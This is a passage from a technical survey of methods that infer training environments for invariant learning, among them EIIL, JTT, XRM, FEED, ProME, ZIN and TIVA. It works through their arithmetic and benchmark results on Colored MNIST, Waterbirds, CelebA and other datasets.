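
| Label noise | Result |
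|---|---|
| Above 20% | EIIL matches or beats IRM with the original environments |
| 10% to 20% | EIIL does worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| Below 10% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

The same arithmetic explains why EIIL succeeds at high noise and fails when noise is low. Suppose the noise is 10%, so that shape has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and colour 0.7. If the reference model relies on shape, its errors produce the harmful split by shape agreement described earlier. The IRMv1 penalty is 8.4 for a shape predictor with weight 0.8 and zero for a colour predictor with weight 0.7. EIIL therefore penalises the correct feature, even though ERM alone would have produced a good model.

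EIIL did well at every noise level when the hand-coded colour classifier replaced the reference model, which confirmed that the reference model was responsible. A regression experiment supported the same conclusion. The reference model's reliance on a cause of the target and on an effect of it was set by hand, and EIIL recovered the correct relation only when the model relied mostly on the effect.

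EIIL therefore works best where ERM fails badly, and can do harm where ERM already works. It fails on MCOLOR for the same reason, because colour there is both the stronger feature and the invariant one. Training accuracy doesn't indicate which case applies, so later methods try to make the reference model depend on the shortcut more consistently.

### Giving the errors more weight

In *Just Train Twice* (JTT), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use the same errors without an invariance penalty. They train a first model by ERM for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second model by ERM on a data set in which each of these examples appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

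In Colored MNIST, suppose the first model relies on colour, so that its errors are the 15% of images where colour disagrees with the label. If each error is given a weight of about 5.7, the errors count as much as all the other images together, and colour carries no information about the label. A model trained on the reweighted data predicts from shape at any weight between about 1.9 and 17. At lower weights it still relies on colour, and at higher weights it learns to predict the opposite of what colour suggests, because colour disagrees with the label so often.

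Something like this overcorrection happened when Creager and colleagues ran LfF, which also reweights examples based on a first model's errors. With the default setting, its accuracy was 15.0% in training and 90.0% in the test environment. No predictor based on shape alone can exceed 75%, so the model must have learned to reverse the colour rule.

JTT improved worst-group accuracy on all four data sets in the paper, including CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences relate, and the shortcut is the presence of negation words.

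| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | JTT | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds is higher than EIIL's 78.7%, but the two papers tuned their models differently, and their ERM baselines differ by 12 points. In its own experiments, each method closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels did about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments, which fits with EIIL's result there.

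These scores also depend on a validation set with group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The first model's training length is an important setting. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well, while shorter or longer training gave less informative errors. Recomputing the errors every 10 epochs during the second stage reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, which supports freezing the partition, as EIIL also does.

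### What the errors contain

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to examine JTT's error set on Waterbirds. The set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the rarest group, but these made up only 19.1% of it. From these percentages and the group sizes, we estimate that the set held about 260 of the 4,795 training images, and that just over half of the set was waterbirds on water. The background is not misleading for those birds, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the model misclassified them because waterbirds are rare, at 23% of the training images.

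These extra images are useful for JTT because they help balance the classes. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group made almost no difference, so the mix of groups matters more than the particular images.

The same set would be less suitable as an environment for IRM. Background would agree with the label in about 54% of the error set and 97% of the remaining images, still a large difference. But waterbirds would make up roughly 70% of the error set and only 20% of the rest. As with brightness bins, this imbalance can make the invariant feature look unstable too. It is therefore essential to check the class balance of an error split before using it with a penalty.

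An environment of 260 images is also small for estimating a penalty. *ProME* (2026) avoids small environments by ranking the training examples after a period of ERM training and splitting them at the median. It ranks each example by how much closer its features are to the typical features of its own class than to those of the other class. It then trains on the two halves with the IRMv1 penalty and a V-REx-style penalty.

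On Colored MNIST, if the reference model relies only on colour, a median split weakens the signal but keeps it usable. The lower half contains all the images where colour disagrees with the label, plus enough others to fill it, so colour agrees with the label in 70% of the images there and 100% in the upper half. The IRMv1 penalty for the colour predictor is 0.35, still nine times its value in the original environments.

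If the reference model also uses shape, the median split can go wrong where the error split does not. If we rank the images by the probability that the most accurate predictor assigns to their labels, the lower half contains every image on which colour or shape disagrees with the label. Shape agrees with the label in 50% of the lower half and 100% of the upper half, so its agreement varies more between the halves than colour's does. The IRMv1 penalty is 0.5 for the shape predictor and 0.35 for the colour predictor, so the penalty now favours colour, the shortcut.

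## Making the reference model rely on the shortcut

An error split works only to the extent that the reference model relies on the shortcut. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, colour and shape point to different labels in 32.5% of the images. A reference model that relies only on colour follows colour in all of them. The table shows how the split changes if the model instead follows shape in a random share of them. It lists how often each feature agrees with the label, first among the model's errors and then among its correct answers.

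| Share of conflicts in which the model follows shape | Colour agrees with label (errors / correct answers) | Shape agrees with label (errors / correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 100% | 75% / 75% |
| 20% | 25% / 97% | 53% / 80% |
| 50% | 53% / 93% | 28% / 87% |

At 20%, shape already looks unstable, but colour still looks less stable. Above about 40%, shape's agreement differs more between the two subsets than colour's does, so an invariance penalty is likely to favour the shortcut.

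### Stopping the reference model early

The simplest way to get a model that relies on the shortcut is to stop training before it learns much else, as EIIL and JTT do. On Colored MNIST, the training loss falls quickly for images whose colour agrees with the label. For the other images, it rises at first and falls only when the network starts to memorise them. If training stops before then, the images the model misclassifies are mostly those whose colour disagrees with the label.

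Early stopping adds no computation, but the results depend heavily on when training stops. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) built error splits on Waterbirds after different amounts of training and ran Group DRO on them. Worst-group accuracy was 79% with the best stopping point and 68% without early stopping, compared with 87% using the true groups.

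The training data alone can't be used to decide when to stop training the reference model, so people usually choose the point that gives the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Without those labels, the method can do worse than ERM. In the comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues, EIIL's worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls from 77.8% to 41.7% when the validation set has no group labels, while ERM reaches 63.3% without them. They also point out that anyone who has such labels could use them to retrain the network's last layer, which already gives excellent worst-group accuracy.

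Some methods replace early stopping with a very small network or strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They have the same difficulty, because someone still has to choose the network size or the decay strength.

### A loss that favours easy examples

FEED, short for frustratingly easy environment discovery, changes the reference model's loss so that it keeps relying on whatever it learned first. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the *generalised cross-entropy* loss is

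$$\ell_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. Differentiating shows how the two losses are related:

$$\nabla \ell_q = p_y^{\,q}\;\nabla(-\log p_y).$$

Each example's usual gradient is now multiplied by a factor that is near 1 if the model already fits the example and near 0 if the model is confidently wrong.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to the label that colour suggests. Under cross-entropy, each example pulls on the model's output with strength $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. On Colored MNIST, the 15% of images that break the colour rule have a total pull of $0.15\times0.9=0.135$, compared with $0.85\times0.1=0.085$ for the rest. Training therefore makes the model less confident in colour or leads it to use other features. With $q=0.7$, the totals become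 0.027 and 0.079, so training makes the model rely on colour even more confidently.

The loss does not change which feature predicts best, however. If the true probability of label 1 for some input is $\pi$, the prediction $p$ that minimises the expected loss satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)^{1/(1-q)} \qquad (q<1).$$

With $q=0.7$, a true probability of 0.85 gives a prediction of 0.997, which is more extreme but on the same side of one half. A flexible network trained to the optimum would therefore make the same decisions as ERM, so the loss amplifies the shortcut only because the network learns it first.

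LfF uses a similar loss for its biased first model. FEED adds a second device, which is to train the reference model only on examples that fit the shortcut:

1. Divide the training set at random into two equal environments.
2. Train the reference model for one epoch on the first environment, using generalised cross-entropy.
3. For every training example, compare the model's ordinary cross-entropy with that of a mirror-image model that uses the shortcut in reverse.
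4. Move the example to the first environment if the reference model has the lower loss, and to the second if the mirror image does.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and use the final assignment as the partition.

If the mirror-image model swaps the two class probabilities, step 4 sorts the examples by whether the reference model classifies them correctly. As images whose colour disagrees with the label leave the first environment, colour becomes a perfect predictor there, while shape still agrees with the label only 75% of the time. The reference model can therefore come to rely on colour even if colour was the weaker feature at the start. When the label noise in Colored MNIST is only 10%, an ERM reference model relies on shape and EIIL fails, but FEED still separates the images exactly by whether colour agrees with the label.

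Square-MNIST is a harder test because its shortcut is not much easier to learn than the invariant feature. The images are grey, and the shortcut is a small square near a corner instead of colour. An ERM model learns a mixture of the square and the digit.

| Square-MNIST | Square agrees with label, environment 1 | Square agrees with label, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FEED | more than 99% | 1% to 5% |
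| EIIL | 85% | about 10% |

Invariant learning did poorly on EIIL's split and better on FEED's, even though EIIL's split looks good by this measure, with the square's agreement differing by about 75 points. This is probably because a mixed reference model's errors also depend on the digit, as in the table at the start of this section, and the square's agreement alone doesn't measure this dependence.

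FEED failed on Square-MNIST when it used ordinary cross-entropy instead of the generalised loss, because it sorted the images by label, which is useless for invariant learning. Even with the generalised loss, the model needed to train for five epochs on the random environments before the reassignments began, so the length of this delay has to be chosen as well as $q$.

On Waterbirds, FEED assigned 50 of the 56 waterbirds with land backgrounds to the second environment, and most of the other six had backgrounds that looked like water. But it also assigned 195 waterbirds with water backgrounds to that environment, almost four times as many. JTT's error set had the same problem, so the class balance of FEED's environments needs the same check.

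### Errors on held-out examples

Pezeshki and colleagues propose cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which does not need early stopping. It evaluates each example with a model that was not trained on it.

A network can memorise a picture of a waterbird on land, which removes the picture from the training errors. But memorising one such exception does little to help the network classify others. A second network that relies on the background and was not trained on this picture will still classify the bird as a landbird. Held-out errors can therefore reveal exceptions even after long training.

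Holding out data is not enough by itself, because an ordinary model also learns something about the birds. Pezeshki and colleagues estimate that ERM models would classify roughly half of the minority examples correctly, which would scatter the exceptions over both environments. XRM therefore changes the labels during training to make its models more biased:

1. Divide the training set at random into two halves and give each half to one of two networks, the *twins*.
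2. Train each twin on its own half, with a cross-entropy loss that gives the classes equal weight.
3. At each step, ask the other twin for its prediction on every example. If it predicts a class with probability $p$, replace the example's current label by that class with probability $\left(p-\frac1C\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$, where $C$ is the number of classes.
4. Continue until training converges.
5. Compare both twins' predictions with the original labels. An example goes into the "mistake" environment if either twin gets it wrong, and into the other environment if both are right.

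With two classes, the flip probability in step 3 is $2p-1$. A twin with $p=0.5$ never flips a label, while one with $p=0.9$ flips it 80% of the time. This rule prevents random flips at the start of training. Confident held-out mistakes usually come from the shortcut, so most flips remove a counterexample to it. The twins then rely on the shortcut more, which causes further flips.

On Colored MNIST, this loop can end when the labels have flipped for all of the 15% of images whose colour doesn't match their label. Colour then predicts every current label, and shape's agreement with the labels has fallen from 75% to 67.5%. The twins now classify by colour alone, and their mistakes on the original labels give the ideal split. But the loop can also end with the labels flipped to match shape, and colour then agrees with 67.5% of them. The twins are likely to reach the first end point only if they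 learn colour first.

XRM chooses its own settings, such as the learning rate, by counting the labels that differ from the originals at the end of training. It picks the setting with the most flips because it treats each flip as evidence that the twins rely on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, this count correlated strongly with the worst-group accuracy that Group DRO later reached. The criterion can fail on Colored MNIST, where relying on shape produces more flips (25%) than relying on the colour shortcut (15%). It works there only if none of the settings compared leads the twins to rely on shape.

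XRM takes about as long as one ERM run, which is ten minutes on Waterbirds. Both holding out data and flipping labels turned out to be essential. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Group DRO, with the class labels used as groups in the first column.

| | Class labels only | XRM | Human group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.7% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 67.8% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
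| MultiNLI | 68.9% | 72.8% | 75.3% |
| CivilComments | 65.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Average | 68.5% | 79.4% | 81.4% |

An earlier version of the paper, *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023), reported almost equal values for the two averages, 80.4% and 80.5%. Over a wider set of seven tasks, XRM averaged 77.3% and the human labels 70.8%, but that lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. The human labels for that task are the original environments, in which colour predicts the class well, and Group DRO reached only 10.2% with them, compared with 69.5% with XRM. On the other six tasks, the human labels were ahead by about two points on average.

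These experiments used Group DRO and methods that rebalance the data, so they don't test XRM's environments with an IRM penalty. The mistake environment is also likely to contain mislabelled examples, since a confident held-out error is a known sign of a wrong label.

XRM fails when the easier feature is the invariant one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested four versions of Colored MNIST and report average test accuracy.

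| Invariant feature | Invariant feature agrees with label in training | Shortcut agrees with label in training | ERM | XRM with Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (Colored MNIST) | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour (MCOLOR) | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |

In the third version, ERM relies on colour even though shape predicts the training labels better, so ease of learning mattered more than predictive strength. Because of this reliance, XRM splits the data against colour in all four cases. This is right in the first two and wrong in the other two, and we cannot tell from the pooled training data which case applies. FEED has the same limit, because it uses the same pooled data and also treats the easier feature as the shortcut.

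*Memorization-aware training*, the method in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), uses XRM's held-out predictions without a hard division of the data into exceptions and ordinary examples. It uses them to shift the model's outputs inside the loss, which raises the loss on examples with wrong held-out predictions and lowers it on examples with correct ones. The method still relies on the twins having learned the shortcut.

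### Clusters in the reference model's features

An ERM model's internal features may reveal the shortcut even when its final predictions are correct. In *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) trained a network on Colored MNIST and used k-means to group the training images into eight clusters by their features in the second-to-last layer. The clusters were 99.99% pure in colour but only 85.13% pure in class, so images of the same colour were grouped together even when their labels differed.

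The method builds two environments from these clusters. In each cluster, the images of the less common class are the minority cases, which probably break the shortcut. The first environment contains the minority cases from all clusters. The second contains the same cases plus an equal number of images from the majority classes.

If the clusters follow colour exactly, colour agrees with the label in 0% of the first environment and 50% of the second, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Colour's agreement differs by 50 points between these environments, compared with 10 between the original ones. However, only 15% of the images break the colour rule, so the two environments together contain at most 30% of the training set and the rest goes unused.

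| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM on all the data | 16.9% |
| ERM on the balanced environment | 65.7% |
| IRM on the two inferred environments | 68.0% |
| ERM on grey images | 72.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from balancing the data, and IRM adds 2.3 points. The standard test set somewhat favours this method, because colour is reversed in the first environment as it is at test time. Le and colleagues therefore varied how often colour agreed with the label at test time. IRM's accuracy stayed roughly constant, while ERM trained on both inferred environments together did better when colour agreed with the label less often. That ERM model had learned the reversed colour rule, which IRM had mostly avoided.

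The method needs no early stopping and adds only a clustering step. Le and colleagues say it places no restrictions on the reference model, but the model's features must still group images by the shortcut more than by the class. This difference narrowed when the shortcut was weaker. With colour agreement of 80% instead of 85%, colour purity fell to 96.25% and class purity rose to 90.65%. They tested the method only on Colored MNIST and leave multiple classes and multiple shortcuts to future work.

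An example with skin cancer images shows a limit of every method in this section. In one collection, almost half of the benign images show a coloured patch that hospital staff had put on the skin, and none of the malignant images do. A cluster of images with patches would therefore have no minority cases. A model that treats patches as a sign of a benign lesion would make no errors on these images, so a split would have no exceptions to separate from the rest.

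### Splitting with the model being trained

Every method so far takes the partition from a separate reference model, whose features may differ from the final model's. *ProME*, the median-split method described earlier, avoids this mismatch by continuing to train the network that produced the partition. The standard version keeps the partition fixed from then on.

The method scales every feature vector $\phi(x)$ to length 1. It averages the vectors in each class and scales the average to length 1 as well, which gives the class *prototype* $\mu_c$. An example's margin is its similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to that of the other class:

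$$s(x;y) = \cos(\phi(x),\mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x),\mu_{\text{other}}).$$

The network classifies with the same two similarities, so it misclassifies an example when the margin is negative. Splitting by error would cut the data at a margin of zero, while ProME cuts at the median. Ranking by margin gives the same order as ranking by this classifier's logistic loss, so the prototypes add no new information about which examples are hard.

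The median cut avoids small environments, doesn't require guessing how many examples break the shortcut, and still works when the model makes few errors. But if a share $\pi$ of the examples break the shortcut, they can make up at most $2\pi$ of the lower half. On Waterbirds, about 5% of the training birds are on the unusual background, so they can make up at most about 10% of the lower half.

The paper reports much higher figures for Waterbirds, with conflicting birds making up 68% of the low-margin environment and 1% of the high-margin one. These figures appear to describe test images, where half of the birds are on the unusual background. For the training images, the paper gives a balanced accuracy of 0.74, which is the average of the share of conflicting birds in the low-margin half and the share of ordinary birds in the high-margin half. From this we estimate that about 95% of the conflicting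 birds are in the low-margin half, close to the best that a median cut allows.

*ProME* also proves a bound on the worst risk among $K$ inferred environments:

$$\max_e R^e \;\le\; \bar R + \sqrt{(K-1)\operatorname{Var}(R^1,\dots,R^K)},$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean risk. With two environments this is an equality, because the risks lie at equal distances above and below their mean. The variance is the V-REx penalty, so lowering the penalty and the mean risk together lowers the worst risk in the inferred environments.

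The true groups matter more, and the paper's bound for them requires an *alignment condition*, which is that every true group has a distribution close to that of some inferred environment. Closeness is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most $\rho$ for every group and the loss lies between 0 and $B$, the worst group risk exceeds the bound above by at most $B\rho$.

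The paper does not estimate $\rho$, but it must be large on Waterbirds given the group sizes. The 56 waterbirds on land can make up at most 2.3% of an environment that contains half of the 4,795 images. The event "waterbird on land" has probability 1 in that group and at most 0.023 in either environment, so $\rho$ is at least 0.977. The worst-group accuracy guaranteed by the bound is therefore no higher than 2.3%, which is too low to be useful in practice.

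Average worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. About three quarters of that gain comes from CivilComments, where the score rose from 71.7% to 78.7%. On Waterbirds it rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. The paper took the other methods' scores from their own publications, so the training conditions differed.

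These scores also depend on a validation set with group labels, which ProME uses for training as well as for choosing settings. After the invariant training, ProME freezes several saved versions of the network and fits a new linear classifier to each on the validation set, giving every group equal weight. It then keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the same set. A controlled experiment on Waterbirds measures how much this step contributes to the final result.

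| Version | Before the new classifier | After the new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Partition from the model in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Same partition, no invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Partition from a separate, frozen model | 69.0% | 90.6% |

Before the new classifier was added, both the penalty and the source of the partition made a clear difference, which supports using the model in training. Afterwards, the three versions differ by no more than the variation between runs. The 87.0% average is therefore weak evidence for the median split, since a group-labelled validation set seems to make up for a worse partition on this data set.

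### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on which labels are available and then on how much easier the shortcut is to learn. XRM has the best evidence when there are no group labels, and FEED is an alternative for two-class problems. The last column of the table lists warning signs, but they may all be absent when the invariant feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, as on MCOLOR.

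| Method | Main assumption | Extra labels used | Settings to tune | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | The model learns the shortcut before the invariant feature | Usually group labels on the validation set | Stopping point | The error set changes greatly with the stopping point |
| FEED | The shortcut is easier to learn, even if it is weaker | None | $q$, delay before reassignment | Each environment contains mostly one class |
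| XRM | Confident held-out mistakes come from the shortcut | None | Twins' training settings, chosen by flip count | Labels keep flipping, or the twins disagree |
| Feature clusters | Features group examples by shortcut more than by class | None | Number of clusters, layer | Clusters contain almost no minority cases |
| ProME | Examples that break the shortcut have low margins after the ERM stage | Group labels on the validation set, for fitting and selection | Length of the ERM stage, penalty weight | Many margins lie close to the median, so small changes in the features move many examples |

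## Using side information, or learning the split with the model

Splitting the data by a reference model's errors can fail without warning when the invariant feature is easier to learn than the shortcut. ZIN instead learns the partition from an auxiliary variable, such as time or place. Later methods look for such a variable inside the input, change the penalty, or group examples without side information.

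### How ZIN learns a partition

ZIN trains a small network $\rho$ that sees only the auxiliary variable $z_i$ of each example. It returns $K$ probabilities that sum to 1, one for each pseudo-environment. Write $R_k$ for the loss in pseudo-environment $k$, where example $i$ counts with weight $\rho_k(z_i)$:

$$R_k(f)=\frac1n\sum_i \rho_k(z_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

ZIN adds this network to the minimax problem for the regret penalty. The main model still minimises its risk plus $\lambda$ times the total regret, but $\rho$ is now trained alongside the local classifiers $w_k$ to maximise the regret.

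Because the probabilities sum to 1, the shared classifier's losses $R_k(w\circ\Phi)$ add up to the pooled risk $R(w\circ\Phi)$ for every partition, so the penalty is largest when the local classifiers have the smallest total loss. With the local classifiers fixed, the best $\rho$ sends each value of $z$ to the classifier with the lowest average loss on examples with that value. Alternating this step with refitting the classifiers is a form of clustering, similar to k-means.

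The clustering also shows why ZIN can't assign each example independently. Suppose $K=2$, and one local classifier always predicts the first class while the other always predicts the second. Independent assignment could match every example to the classifier that predicts its label. This would sort the data by label, and training would then return the ERM solution, as we saw with EIIL's binning heuristic. An assignment based on time can't do this if both classes occur at every time, because all examples from the same time get the same assignment.

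This protection weakens when few examples share a value of $z$. In Colored MNIST, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, but in a group of $n$ images the observed rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/n}$. A partition could put the groups with high rates in one environment and those with low rates in the other. The table shows how much shape's agreement with the label would then appear to differ between the two environments. For comparison, colour's agreement differs by 10 points between the original environments.

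| Images sharing each value of $z$ | Apparent difference in shape's agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 points |
| 25 | 14 points |
| 100 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points |

A timestamp unique to each image can therefore act as an index if $\rho$ is flexible enough to memorise it. Lin and colleagues use a two-layer network with 32 hidden units, which limits memorisation. Rounding times to months or locations to regions would limit it further.

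### The updates in practice

To avoid training the local classifiers, Lin and colleagues replace the regret with the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the shared classifier's weights, $\sum_k\|\nabla_w R_k\|^2$. A large gradient means that changing the shared classifier would lower the loss in that environment. Training then has two stages:

1. At each step, update the main model to lower the ordinary risk, and update $\rho$ to raise the gradient penalty.
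2. Freeze $\rho$, then train the main model on the risk plus $\lambda$ times the gradient penalty.

In the simulations below, each stage took half of the 4,000 epochs. The CelebA experiments also used a frozen pretrained network below the trainable layers, because IRM tends to overfit with large networks.

Lin and colleagues criticise EIIL because it doesn't optimise the partition and the model jointly, but their own implementation also fixes the partition before it applies the penalty to the model. The main remaining difference between the methods is what the partition may depend on. An experiment with simulated locations isolates this difference. The shortcut's reliability varied with one coordinate but not the other, and the invariant feature predicted the label correctly 80% of the time. The table gives average and worst accuracy over four test sets that differ in how reliable the shortcut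 is.

| Method | Input to the partition | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIN | Both coordinates | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| ZIN | The coordinate that matters | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| ZIN | The other coordinate | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| ZIN | Model inputs | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| ZIN | Model inputs and labels | 71.1% | 58.9% |
| EIIL | Each example separately | 71.0% | 58.7% |
| ERM | None | 56.2% | 16.6% |

ZIN scores almost the same as EIIL when it can use inputs and labels, and almost the same as ERM when it has only the irrelevant coordinate. The auxiliary variable therefore accounts for nearly all of ZIN's advantage here.

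### How many environments

Lin and colleagues use two environments by default and found that the number mattered little, especially with four or more. Two can be enough for a single shortcut because ZIN only has to separate the times or places where the shortcut is more reliable from those where it is less reliable.

In another simulation, they divided a map into four blocks but gave the shortcut only two levels of reliability. ZIN merged the blocks with the same reliability and reached a worst accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 82.2% for IRM with the four true blocks. They suggest that the duplicated environments lowered IRM's accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because ZIN also did better when all four blocks differed, with 86.3% against IRM's 83.8%.

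The theory's guarantee is more demanding when the model must recover the invariant features from a linear mixture. It then requires as many sufficiently different environments as the original guarantee for IRM. For an input with 100 dimensions and a representation of rank 10, that means more than 100, so the guarantee does not cover the results with two environments.

### Experiments beyond Colored MNIST

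The main simulation uses time as the auxiliary variable. In the version below, the invariant feature predicts the label correctly for 90% of examples, and the shortcut is less reliable in the second half of the period than in the first. The table gives the lowest accuracy across test sets in which the shortcut is right for between 10% and 99.9% of examples.

| Shortcut's reliability in the two halves | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with true halves |
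|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% and 70% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 99.9% and 80% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 99.9% and 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

ZIN stays within one point of IRM in every row. EIIL scores far below ERM in the first row, where the shortcut's average reliability is about 85% and the invariant feature is stronger, but well above ERM in the last row, where the shortcut is stronger. This fits the earlier finding that EIIL works best when ERM relies heavily on the shortcut.

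Lin and colleagues then predicted house prices, using the year of construction as the auxiliary variable. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and tested on houses built from 1951 to 2000. ZIN had a mean squared error of 0.334 on the test houses, compared with 0.476 for ERM and 0.446 for IRM with ten-year periods as environments. Fixed ten-year periods may therefore split the data poorly even when the year is a useful variable.

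On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the shortcut. ZIN had no access to the gender annotation but could use up to seven others, such as age and eyeglasses.

| Method | Average test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN with one annotation | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN with four annotations | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN with seven annotations | 76.3% | 67.3% |
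| IRM with environments based on gender | 78.4% | 75.0% |

More annotations helped, which supports the advice to use as much valid side information as possible. High cheekbones, one of the seven annotations, is a doubtful choice because smiling, the label, raises the cheeks, and an effect of the label violates the preserving condition.

The last task was to classify land cover, such as grassland, from satellite measurements. Models were trained outside Africa and tested both there and in Africa. In Africa, ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% with latitude and longitude and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. Lin and colleagues say the climate result was weaker because climate itself helps to predict land cover. Giving climate to ERM as an ordinary input raised its accuracy outside Africa from 75.9% to 76.6% but lowered it in Africa to 54.8%.

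### TIVA: finding the variable inside the input

With ZIN, someone has to choose the auxiliary variable. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to find one automatically in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*. Their method, TIVA, looks for a part of the input, $u(x)$, that is independent of the label. A second network then maps $u(x)$ to environments.

Independence of the label is something we can test, whereas ZIN's condition concerns independence *given the invariant features*, which we don't know. TIVA connects the two through a causal argument:

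1. Assume *faithfulness*: variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, never because two effects happen to cancel.
2. A variable that is independent of the label then can't be one of its effects, direct or indirect.
3. Given its direct causes, the label is independent of every variable that is not one of its effects.
4. The variable therefore adds nothing about the label once the direct causes are known, as ZIN requires.

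The variable must also be informative about how the shortcut changes. Random noise is independent of the label but carries no such information. When Tan and colleagues replaced time with noise in a simulation, worst accuracy was 55.0%, close to ERM's 57.3%.

TIVA has two ways to find $u(x)$. For numerical tables, it puts a learnable gate on each column and trains a predictor with a penalty for every open gate. It then inverts the gates to keep the columns the predictor did not need. This can select the wrong column when two columns carry the same shortcut, because the predictor may close the gate on one of them even though it still depends on the label.

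For images and other complex inputs, TIVA trains four networks. The first extracts $u(x)$, the second encodes the information related to the label, and the third reconstructs the input from both outputs. The fourth learns to predict the label from $u(x)$, and the first learns to make that prediction fail.

The causal argument can fail for this second version because a network can combine variables. In Colored MNIST, let $u(x)$ record whether shape and colour *match each other*. Both labels are equally common among matching and non-matching images, so $u(x)$ is independent of the label. But the resulting split makes shape look less stable than colour:

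| | Shape and colour match | They don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 94% | 35% |
| Colour agrees with label | 94% | 65% |

With the weights used earlier, the IRMv1 penalty is 0.80 for the shape predictor and 0.37 for the colour predictor, so the penalty favours the colour shortcut. The faithfulness assumption rules out this case, but the training procedure does not prevent it.

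TIVA's identification theorem also relies on ZIN's assumption that adding features to a shortcut never makes the penalty vanish. But the main model receives the same input that determines the environments, so a flexible enough model returns to the ERM solution, as it does with any split computed from the image. Removing the selected variables from the main model's input would prevent this.

TIVA nevertheless improved on ERM in most of Tan and colleagues' experiments. With time among the inputs, the gated version had a worst accuracy of 79.6% in the first simulation in the table above, compared with 85.4% for ZIN and 57.3% for ERM. Its worst accuracy dropped to 34.8%, compared with 64.7% for ZIN, when the shortcut changed little and the invariant feature was weaker. On land cover, both versions reached 68.3% in Africa, two points above ZIN with location, although their accuracy outside Africa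 fell to about 68%.

### Changing the penalty: total-variation IRM

ZIN and TIVA both require a penalty weight, which can be hard to set. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) learn this weight during training and also change how the penalty combines environments.

*Total variation* measures how much a function changes over its whole domain. Image restoration uses it to remove noise without blurring sharp edges. Earlier work by Lai and Wang observed that IRM's gradient penalty resembles a total-variation term with squared gradients. They proposed averaging the absolute gradients across environments and then squaring the result:

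$$\text{from}\quad \frac1m\sum_e s_e^2 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \Big(\frac1m\sum_e |s_e|\Big)^2,$$

where $s_e$ is the slope of the risk in environment $e$. For slopes of 0.1 and 0.3, the penalty falls from 0.05 to 0.04. The old form also pushes three times as hard on the steeper slope, while the new one pushes equally on both. The claim that this preserves useful features rests on the analogy with image edges.

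To learn the partition, the method follows ZIN and trains a network that uses auxiliary variables to assign environments so that the penalty is as large as possible. Another network takes the main model's parameters as input, outputs the penalty weight $\lambda$, and is trained to increase the weighted penalty. Since the penalty is never negative, a larger $\lambda$ raises the weighted penalty until the violation disappears. The method therefore behaves much like a schedule that keeps raising $\lambda$, and raises it faster when the violation is large.

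The paper proves that solutions exist if the parameters stay within bounds. Its convergence theorem guarantees only that training settles somewhere, not necessarily at a solution, because the parameters may move a distance of at most $1/k^p$ at step $k$, with $p>1$. For $p=2$, the main model can move no further than about 1.64 in total, whatever the objective is.

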